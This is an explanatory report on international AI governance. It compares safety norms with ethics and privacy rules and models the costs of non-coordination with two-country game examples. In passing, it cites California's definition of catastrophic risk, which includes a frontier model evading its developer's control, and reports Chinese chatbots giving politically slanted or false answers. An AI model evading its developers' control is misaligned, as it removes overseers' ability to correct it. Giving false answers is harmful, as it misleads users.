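# Which AI and Cloud Safety Norms Governments Could Share, and Why Ethics and Privacy Rules Are Harder to Agree On

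## What it means for governments to share a norm

AI safety norms are shared expectations about what governments or companies must or must not do to keep AI and cloud computing from causing serious physical, security or infrastructure harm. One candidate is a duty to test new AI models for their ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Another is a rule that only a human may decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Governments disagree about much of AI policy, including what counts as a fair algorithm, what an AI system may say about politics and who may hold personal data. Safety looks easier to agree on, and a common explanation is what countries lose when each chooses its rules alone. Governments can sign the same text and still behave differently, so testing that explanation requires a careful definition of agreement.

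### Norms, principles and laws

Political scientists mostly define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, nuclear powers or AI companies (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). The actors have to share the standard, so none of them can create a norm just by announcing it. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) illustrates this with commercial cyber espionage, in which a state's hackers steal secrets for the benefit of its companies. The United States condemned the practice, but a norm began to take shape only when China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on.

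A principle is looser than a norm because it describes a goal but leaves open who has to do what. "AI should be safe" is a principle, while "a company must test its model for dangerous capabilities before release" could become a norm once the relevant governments and companies accept that it applies to them. Finnemore suspects that governments often prefer to negotiate principles because the vagueness allows some fudging, and much AI diplomacy fits that description.

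A norm can exist even when governments violate it. Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from actual behaviour, and look for evidence of it in how governments justify themselves. For example, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would have had no need to do unless it recognised an emerging norm against them.

### The forms a norm can take

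On paper, a treaty is the strongest form of shared norm. AI has one general example, the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law drawn up by the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one, by the EU, so the treaty is not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. This first treaty is about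 rights, which somewhat complicates the view that safety is the easier subject to agree on.

Domestic law applies to companies directly. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the effect of national law in 27 countries and covers both high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models.

Technical standards are more detailed and describe how to measure, test or manage something. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, in enough detail that an auditor can certify that the organisation complies. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

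Companies and governments can also make voluntary commitments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. A UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly then called on all member states to be guided by them. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, counts these norms among the group's most notable achievements.

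Leaders' statements are the lightest way for governments to share a norm. At their June 2026 summit in Evian, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed to share evaluations and "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). That wording gives no agency a task or a deadline, so in Finnemore's terms it is closer to a principle than a norm. The leaders made a more concrete commitment to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how the most capable models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

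These forms are not a ranking of how well people comply. Saudi Arabia signed the UN convention on discrimination against women, and Finnemore uses the case to show that writing a belief into law does not prove that anyone shares it. She contrasts this with a voluntary cybersecurity framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which firms adopted widely, partly because doing so helped them win trust from business partners and governments.

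### Same words, same duty, same conduct

Convergence is the process by which countries' rules come to require the same or equivalent conduct. It can stop at three different depths.

The shallowest way to share a norm is to agree on its wording. The Council of Europe treaty obliges its parties to deal with risks from private companies' AI, but lets each choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. All three accepted the same text, but a company in Oslo could still have quite different legal duties from one in Kyiv.

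At the next depth, the legal duty is the same, so an act by a company or ministry that breaks the law in one country would also break it in the other. Conduct may still differ. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) separates the policies that governments adopt from the effects of those policies, and warns that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation. For safety, the third depth, conduct, is what matters, because a law requiring tests does not make an untested model less dangerous. Conduct is also the hardest to observe from abroad, so most claims about convergence in AI policy rest on written texts.

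Holzinger and Knill offer a way to measure how far rules that vary by degree have converged. Suppose three countries give companies 2, 15 and 40 days to report a serious AI failure, and later change the limits to 10, 15 and 20 days. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from about 16 days to about 4, so the rules have converged. The average falls from 19 days to 15, so the rules have also become stricter overall, even though the strictest country relaxed its limit. A third measure, scope, is the number of countries involved. It matters because a few countries can converge on a rule that is far from everyone else's.

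For some rules, there is no agreement on what counts as "strict". Holzinger and Knill mention media regulation, where limiting harmful content conflicts with protecting freedom of information.

### One rule, accepted rules and parallel rules

Harmonisation means that countries adopt one rule, usually because international or EU law requires them to. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which began with 46 countries, is the standard success story. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* credits it with cutting global consumption of the controlled ozone-depleting substances by more than 97%. A single rule can also spread a mistake to every country that adopts it. The protocol encouraged replacing those substances with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance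 be Centralised?*, note that governments corrected this only with a much later amendment.

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rule and accepts the other's as good enough. Australia and New Zealand do this for most goods, so a product that can legally be sold in one country can also be sold in the other. Governments can also accept each other's evidence without accepting each other's rules. Under the OECD's system for chemicals, a safety test done properly in one participating country is accepted in the others, which saves more than €309 million a year. In 2013 the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* described a shift from complete harmonisation towards more flexible options such as these.

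AI has nothing on that scale yet. Before one government can rely on another's test of a model, both need to know that their tests measure the same thing. Government AI institutes have started working on this problem. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institutes' first joint guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results from different evaluators comparable and draw out a model's full abilities during a test. The guidance builds on an earlier NIST publication.

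Rules can also become similar without any agreement. Governments that face the same problem may separately arrive at similar answers, which Holzinger and Knill call independent problem-solving. They may copy a widely used model. They may adjust their rules to stop companies from leaving, which can lower standards, though theoretical work finds that under some conditions competition raises them. A more powerful government or lender may also force a policy on them. So unless one knows how two similar AI laws came about, their similarity is weak evidence that either government worried about the consequences of disagreeing.

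Sometimes it is not enough for governments to adopt the same measure separately. Several countries had smallpox vaccines in the 19th century, but travellers kept bringing the disease back. Eradication came only after governments agreed on a coordinated programme through the World Health Organization in the late 1950s. The organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

### How companies build and run frontier models

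A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer collects a very large amount of text, code and images and sets up a neural network with many billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of the data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. A second phase uses human ratings and automatically graded exercises to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and solve problems. Developers don't program the resulting abilities directly, so they have to test for them. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, note that language models wrote computer code well enough to surprise their developers.

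Developers release AI models in two main ways. Most leading American developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. This lets the developers monitor use, patch the model or switch it off. Other developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish the weights. Anyone in any country with suitable hardware can then run the model or train it further, and the developer cannot take it back.

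Developers measure the amount of computation used to train a model, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk. An advanced chip that sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 800 years to perform that many, while 10,000 such chips wired together in one place would take about a month. The largest training runs now far exceed that threshold.

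Few organisations can assemble such a machine, because it takes scarce chips, very fast connections between them, a great deal of electricity and billions of dollars up front. Abecassis (2024) argues in *Global Governance of Digital Economy* that this spending creates high barriers to entry and may concentrate the market in a few firms and favour places with cheap energy. Investment is already concentrated by country. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate of $763 billion in total AI investment for the United States, against $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined.

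Many developers rent at least part of their compute from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and rents out computing, storage and software over the internet. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A customer can be in one country, sign a contract with a company in a second and have its work done on machines in a third. Hospitals, banks and ministries rent from the same providers. Answering users' requests takes the same kind of specialised chips as training, so a closed model usually still runs in a small number of data centres after release.

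One government's decision can therefore affect users everywhere. On 12 June 2026, days before the Evian summit, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice, as Bitter recounts, and restored them on 1 July. The other G7 governments had no say, and the episode made them more interested in having their own AI capacity.

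### Where governments meet

The United Nations has the widest membership and now has two bodies for AI, both created by a General Assembly resolution in August 2025. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The panel has 40 members and will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It presents its findings to the second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other interested groups meet. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, and that a second will follow in New York in May 2027. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs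 saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, respect for human rights and especially children, and the need for cooperation. These are goals, and none specifies who should do what.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 that many later documents borrow from. The G7 is smaller still, and its leaders met with the heads of leading AI companies at Evian.

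National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have had their own network since 2024. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a new focus on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

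A series of AI summits began in the United Kingdom in 2023 and moved to South Korea, France and India. Geneva will host the fifth on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Technical standards come mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the UN's telecommunication agency, where company engineers draft much of the text.

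The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for a central authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues think that is premature and favour many overlapping forums, which can move faster and survive the failure of any one of them. Cihon and colleagues are more undecided, because bodies with wide membership tend to have weak rules. Getting many countries to agree also takes time. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to reach 38%.

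A small group of similar countries can probably reach deeper agreement. But for frontier AI, such a group leaves out China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the institutes' network. Kerry and colleagues argue that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first. That is a reason to take seriously the understandings the two governments reached in 2026.

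## How safety norms differ from ethics and privacy rules

An understanding between Washington and Beijing on AI safety is of little use if the two governments mean different things by "safety". Officials use "safety", "ethics" and "privacy" loosely, and different laws draw the boundaries between them differently.

### Three kinds of rule

Safety norms are meant to prevent serious physical, security or infrastructure harm. One of the clearest examples is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which makes large developers publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or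 nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A note by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts this focus with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

Safety in this sense includes security, although engineers often separate the two. UNESCO's voluntary *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls "unwanted harms" safety risks and "vulnerabilities to attack" security risks. A safety norm can address either kind of risk, since a stolen model and a malfunctioning one can both cause deaths.

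In this report, an ethics rule is one about fairness, dignity, expression or other values that AI should respect. For example, the UNESCO text asks developers and users to avoid "perpetuating discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes". UNESCO uses "ethics" more broadly. It bases ethics on "human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm", and lists safety and privacy as principles alongside fairness. Under that definition, every safety norm is also an ethics rule, so the term is too broad to help identify which rules governments can share.

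Privacy rules govern who may collect, use, move or see personal data. Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone can be identifiable without being named, for instance from location data or genetic details.

Many laws contain more than one kind of rule. The European Commission says the AI Act addresses risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights". Under Article 3 of the Act, a "serious incident" can be a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. California and the EU both cover deaths, injuries and property damage, but only the EU adds rights. This roughly fits the idea that physical harm is easier to agree on, though two laws are not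 much evidence.

A single government can also change what it counts as safety. When the United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones, as The Independent later recalled. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But its remit includes AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are as much a matter of dignity as of physical harm.

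### One Chinese word for safety and security

The institute's change of name would be hard to notice in Chinese, because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. Chinese engineers use it for everything from car brakes to computer passwords. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) describes how this can cause problems. Suppose engineers claim that a self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard they have identified, but an attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. The security failure defeats the safety claim. If the review documents call both issues *anquan*, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask about attackers. Zhao suggests using the word *anbao* for security instead.

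Chinese AI policy often uses the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy texts, counts 196 uses of *anquan* in the Chinese texts, compared with 371 of "artificial intelligence", and translates *anquan* as "safety". The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), uses "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

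*Anquan* can also refer to political control of content. China's first regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to complete "safety/security evaluations" meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic or social rights (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*).

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines later, more detailed standards, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. They list 31 main risks, some of which match international standards. Violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity and social stability", top the list. Developers have to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update the bank at least once a month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body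 central to drafting the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

The effects showed when Alex Colville, who wrote the analysis, asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the Chinese government's efforts to preserve traditional cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some but also promoted government-sponsored ones.

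This makes it hard to know what a Chinese promise about AI safety covers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promises "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought it showed "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville disagrees and thinks the pledge puts the regime's political security first, pointing out that ten of the signatories had input into the March standards.

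Both are probably right in part, because the Chinese category is wider than the Western one but seems to include much of it. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan notes that this passage follows the document's discussion of food, drug and biological safety, and that AI-generated content is in a separate section. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's framework covers catastrophic risks in more detail than the first, as well as employment and other social impacts.

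Suppose the United States and China both sign a statement that "AI must remain safe and controllable". An American official might mean that engineers can always shut a model down. Chinese leaders used a very similar phrase for years, but Sheehan thinks the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control over AI, and that the phrase had little to do with technical safety. Each government could keep its word and still approve models that the other considers unsafe.

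Governments can interpret the same words differently even without a translation problem. All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted its ethics recommendation, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The text rules out using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", but a government that watches its citizens closely can deny that its own programme is mass surveillance. Negotiators can reduce the problem by naming the harm, because "expert-level help in making a biological weapon" is much less ambiguous than "unsafe AI".

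### Three questions for sorting rules

Since the labels are unreliable, it is better to sort rules by what they do, starting with what they protect. Safety norms protect people's bodies, their property or essential services. Ethics rules protect equal treatment, dignity or expression. Privacy rules protect people's control over information about themselves. This test works well for rules with a single purpose.

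Where the harm falls also helps to distinguish the three kinds of rule, though not neatly. If lax testing in one country helps someone release a dangerous virus, people everywhere are at risk. This is a cross-border externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the country whose rules allowed it. By contrast, *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025) gives an example of bias in which recruitment algorithms systematically favoured men. Most of the women who lose out live in the same country as the employer, so foreign governments have less reason to intervene. But a faulty AI system in a local factory is a domestic safety problem, and personal data crosses borders all the time.

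The third question is whether governments disagree about goals or only about facts and means. Two governments may disagree about whether a model helps novices make a virus, but neither wants it to, and tests can in principle settle the dispute. A dispute over what a chatbot should say about Taiwan is about goals, so tests can't settle it. When Colville's team asked Zhipu's model about the island's democratisation, it replied that there was no such process. Even bitter rivals can share some goals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. Sheehan uses this case to show that a state may want even its adversary to have some safety technologies. Rivals who share a goal may still each want the other to exercise most of the restraint.

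Only the first question should be used to classify a rule. The other two may help explain why safety norms are easier to share, so they can't also be part of the definition. Otherwise, "governments agree more easily on safety" would be true by definition, because any rule they disagreed on would not count as a safety norm.

### Four hard cases

AI systems tend to make more mistakes about groups that are underrepresented in their training data. A medical model might, for example, detect 95% of skin cancers in one ethnic group but only 80% in another. A rule against this would protect both patients' health and their equal treatment, so the first question has two answers. Under the AI Act, too, a missed cancer could count as a serious incident because it harmed the patient's health, breached fundamental rights, or both.

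A safety norm might require the model to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group, while an ethics rule might limit the gap in detection rates between groups to five percentage points. A developer who improved the model's rates to 95% and 86% would meet the safety norm but break the ethics rule. Making the model worse for the better-served group, so that the rates were 84% and 80%, would comply with the ethics rule but violate the safety norm.

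Data can show whether a model meets a minimum standard and whether it achieves equality between groups. Governments would probably find the minimum standard easier to share, because whether equality matters in itself and which groups to compare are disputes about goals. Where the harm falls depends on trade. It stays local if a hospital uses a model built in its own country, but crosses a border if a developer trains a model on one country's patients and sells it to another country's hospitals.

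**Labels on AI-made content.** Labels mostly help people know what they are looking at. UNESCO puts the duty to tell users about AI under transparency, which makes it an ethics rule, though labels may also help prevent fraud. A fake video made in one country can easily deceive people in another, and a label helps those viewers only if their software can read it.

The third question is misleading for content labels, because the EU and China could agree on them while disagreeing about what people may say online. An interview with Tom Abram, published by the Swedish think tank ISDP (2026), names content labelling and technical safety as areas where the two could converge despite deeper differences over state authority. Governments with different ends can sometimes share a rule because it serves them all. A European voter may want a label to recognise a fake politician, while a Chinese official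 may want the same label to control what circulates. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content was due to start on 2 December 2026 after a postponement, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

**Mass persuasion by AI.** A rule against using AI to write millions of personalised messages before an election protects voters' ability to make up their own minds, but many governments would also call it a matter of national security. The AI Act's preamble treats it as both. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, the systemic risks include major accidents, negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

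Governments are unlikely to agree on a common rule against AI manipulation, even though the harm can clearly cross borders, because they would first have to distinguish manipulation from legitimate speech. The Chinese regulator treats keeping a chatbot away from certain political views as a safety measure. Colville points out that the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton lists something very similar, AI that helps authoritarian regimes shape public opinion, among the catastrophic risks. When governments disagree about whether such a practice is a safeguard or a hazard, the harm of having no common rule does little to bring them to agreement.

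A hostile state can exploit a leaked health database. In April 2026, three listings on a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba offered data from UK Biobank, a British research project. The records came from 500,000 people, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026). UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) links the listings to Chinese hospitals with approved research projects. In one case, a postgraduate had used a colleague's login to export the data. The records contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought them. Its committee still wants more research on how easily participants could be identified, because there is "a lack of hard evidence".

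Selling bulk personal data raises security as well as privacy concerns because foreign intelligence services could exploit the records. The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a rule in effect since April 2025, restricts sales and other transfers of such data for that reason. In its earlier proposal, *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), the department explained that hostile governments could use the data to profile soldiers and officials for blackmail or espionage, or to intimidate dissidents and journalists. It also described how journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker and reconstructed the movements of tens of thousands of military and security officials.

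The harm crosses borders, but governments' aims are only partly shared. Every government wants to keep its own citizens' records away from foreign spies, yet many would be glad to have other countries' records. The American proposal names six "countries of concern", including China and Russia, which can hardly join a rule directed against them. Treating privacy as a matter of national security may therefore make a rule more urgent at home but harder to agree on with other countries. Governments can still help in particular cases, as when Alibaba took down the UK Biobank listings with the support of both the British and the Chinese governments.

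### The objection that safety is a value judgement

Critics of the division can argue that "safety" already contains a judgement about whose risks count. California's law treats a single AI-assisted attack that kills 51 people as a catastrophe, but not a faulty medical system that harms thousands of patients one at a time, or anything that results from the federal government's lawful activity. Technical definitions also depend on judgement. The standard that Zhao cites defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, so somebody has to decide which risks people should tolerate.

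Violating people's rights also harms them. The text of the AI Act published by the Council of the EU recognises harm that is "material or immaterial", including psychological and societal harm. De Roucy-Rochegonde mentions software that predicted whether prisoners would reoffend and influenced parole decisions. Someone kept in prison because of a biased prediction loses part of their life, which is hard to describe as a mere difference over values. She also quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who complains that human extinction is a more "sensational and captivating" topic than Kenyan workers who moderate content for $1.32 an hour.

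On this view, a government that puts ethics aside because agreement is difficult has chosen to ignore some people's injuries. British critics had a similar worry when their government renamed its institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society.

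Much of this is correct, so safety and ethics differ in degree. But the distinction can still help predict where governments will agree. Governments with very different values all want to avoid a pandemic that could reach their own population, but they openly disagree about what citizens may say. This does not make safety more important than ethics. In a given year, biased parole software may do far more damage than a model that could help build a weapon but nobody misuses.

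Values also affect how much risk governments will accept. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party phrase that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A government that believes this may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and still reject a test that would delay its companies by six months.

Diplomats may also spend their time on the rules they expect governments to agree on. Discrimination would then get less attention, even though nobody had decided that it matters less.

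## What countries lose when they do not coordinate

The losses countries suffer when each chooses its rules alone might explain agreement on safety. That depends on where the losses come from, how they differ between policy areas, and whether an agreement to avoid them would last.

### The cost of non-coordination

Take a group of countries and add up everything AI does for their people, then subtract the harm it causes and the expense of the rules. Call the result total welfare, or W. Then:

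cost of non-coordination = W under the best joint rules − W when each country chooses alone

The loss from not coordinating can't be negative, because governments acting together could always pick the rules they would have picked separately. It can easily be zero, though. The best joint rules may differ from country to country, and for some problems the best arrangement is to let each country choose its own.

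Joint rules can raise the total, W, and still leave some countries worse off. If W rose by 10 but one country lost 5, its government would refuse the rules unless the others compensated it.

The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of reaching an agreement and living under it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules and can involve very long negotiations. Cihon and colleagues add that the resulting institution could be slow and brittle. If joint rules would reduce two countries' combined losses by 10, but the drawbacks would amount to 6 for each country, or 12 in total, they would be better off without a treaty.

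Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into the formula for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that computer scientists can't give quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, and that tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. At best, researchers can say in which areas countries probably lose a lot by not coordinating.

### Where the losses come from

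*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare et al., 2024) lists four reasons for governments to handle an AI issue internationally: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability.

A government choosing a rule compares its cost with the harm to its own people and leaves out harm abroad, so the rule ends up weaker than the world as a whole would want. AI is especially prone to this cross-border externality because so few countries build the leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes 64.5% of the notable models developed in 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China. Hospitals and banks elsewhere build on the same few models, so a single flaw can cause failures in many countries whose governments had no say in how the developer tested the model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues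 that such harms are a structural feature of AI supply chains and will probably become more frequent and severe.

Benefits cross borders too. If one government pays for a thorough test and publishes the results, every other government can use them for free, so each has a reason to let someone else pay.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules. The threat of it can do damage even if no company moves, because a government that fears losing companies may weaken its rules in advance.

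Some governments would like to check frontier models but lack the staff or access to do so. Developers know what data they used and what went wrong during training, but often disclose little of it, and few outsiders could afford to rebuild a model to find out. Coordination lets one competent tester serve many countries. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala suggests that governments with few regulators could align their laws with international technical standards instead of building complex structures of their own. But *Position* (2026), which argues for technical protocols that let different countries' AI rules work together, warns that these protocols may shut out small companies and firms from poorer countries unless they are open and cheap to follow.

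Poor interoperability wastes money. *Position* points out that one country may classify an AI system as low risk and another as high risk, so its developer has to repeat assessments or stay out of a market. Poor interoperability can also make safety measures less effective, because a warning is of little use to a government that can't tell how serious the sender thinks the problem is. Nuclear regulators addressed this with the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which rates events from 1 to 7, so that "level 5" means the same thing in Japan and France. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses that scale as a model for a shared classification of AI risks.

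The four factors overlap. A government that can't supervise its AI companies may attract developers who want to avoid supervision, and their products may then harm people abroad. Scoring that country separately on capacity, arbitrage and externalities would count some of the same damage three times.

These problems also differ in how much governments' interests conflict. Every country would be better off without incompatible formats, but with externalities and arbitrage, a government may benefit from being the one that doesn't act.

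It is less certain whether these factors drive governments towards common rules. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls cross-border externalities a likely reason for efforts to regulate AI globally, but says earlier research was mainly descriptive or policy-oriented and did little to test theories.

### How nine policy areas compare

Dennis and colleagues used the four factors to assess nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models. They found strong benefits from international governance in five and "lower or mixed" benefits in four.

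| Policy area | What governments would be coordinating | Benefit of handling it internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | What cloud providers must know and report about large customers | Strong |
| Content provenance | Ways to tell where an image, video or text came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting and sharing reports of AI failures | Strong |
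| Risk management protocols | Steps a developer takes to find and reduce risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Who may collect, use or move personal data | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who may obtain advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair differences in how a system treats groups | Lower or mixed |

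This mostly fits the idea that safety norms are easier to share, since privacy and bias are both in the weaker group. But content provenance did well even though it is largely about honesty towards viewers, and chip distribution did not, even though governments treat it as a matter of national security. Chips may be an exception because a government that restricts them often wants a rival to have fewer, so the two have no common aim that a joint rule could serve, however much is at stake.

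ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report from the UN's telecommunication agency, suggests a different list of items to regulate internationally, which might include AI in warfare, human rights, interoperability and standards, as well as data privacy and cross-border data flows. Part of the disagreement over privacy may be about whose benefit counts. A company that sends customer records to six countries would save a lot if their rules were compatible, but most of its customers might notice no difference.

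The ranking is about what countries would gain from coordinating. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the institutes that worked on the study, treats the ranking as advice on priorities and suggests leaving the four weaker areas to national governments or to lighter forms of cooperation. Predicting what countries will sign requires looking at what each government would do if it expected the others to cooperate.

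### Four two-country cases

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to require a safeguard, such as a test that developers must run before releasing a model. The numbers are expected losses in billions of dollars, so a 10% chance of losing $100 billion counts as 10. The safeguard removes all risk from the companies of the country that requires it, and each government cares only about its own country.

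In the simplest case, the harm stays within one country. Suppose a country expects to lose 10 without a safeguard, and the safeguard costs 3. Each government gains 7 by adopting it alone, whatever the other does. The countries therefore lose nothing by not coordinating, even though the safeguard is worthwhile. A rule for AI systems that control machinery in local factories might fit this case.

Now suppose each country without a safeguard imposes an expected loss of 10 on itself and another 10 on its neighbour, and the safeguard costs 15, perhaps because it delays profitable products. Each country loses 20 if neither adopts the safeguard, but only 15 if both do. A country that adopts it alone loses 25, which is 15 for the safeguard plus 10 from its neighbour, while the neighbour loses only 10.

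Each government loses less by not adopting the safeguard, whatever the other does. If B has no safeguard, A loses 20 without one and 25 with one. If B has the safeguard, A loses 10 without it and 15 with it. B faces the same choice, so neither adopts it, and together they lose 40, which is 10 more than if both had adopted it. An agreement would leave each of them 5 better off, but each could then save another 5 by breaking the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

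The third case is a weakest-link problem. Developers in both countries might have models that could help someone make a dangerous virus. A terrorist group would need to steal only the less protected model, and the resulting epidemic would reach everybody. Suppose each country loses 10 if either is unguarded, and loses 3 by adopting the safeguard. If both adopt it, each loses 3 instead of 10. A country that adopts it alone loses 13, 3 from the safeguard and 10 from the epidemic it failed to prevent.

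Neither country gains by cheating. If B has the safeguard, A loses 3 by adopting it and 10 by not adopting it. But if either country doubts the other, both may decide to save their money. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

In the last case, two governments want to exchange reports about AI failures. There is no danger to guard against, but each gains 4 if the reports have the same format and nothing if they don't. Once the formats match, neither has a reason to change. They may still argue about which format to use. If each valued its own format at 5 and the other's at 3, each would push for its own but would rather accept the other's than have no common format.

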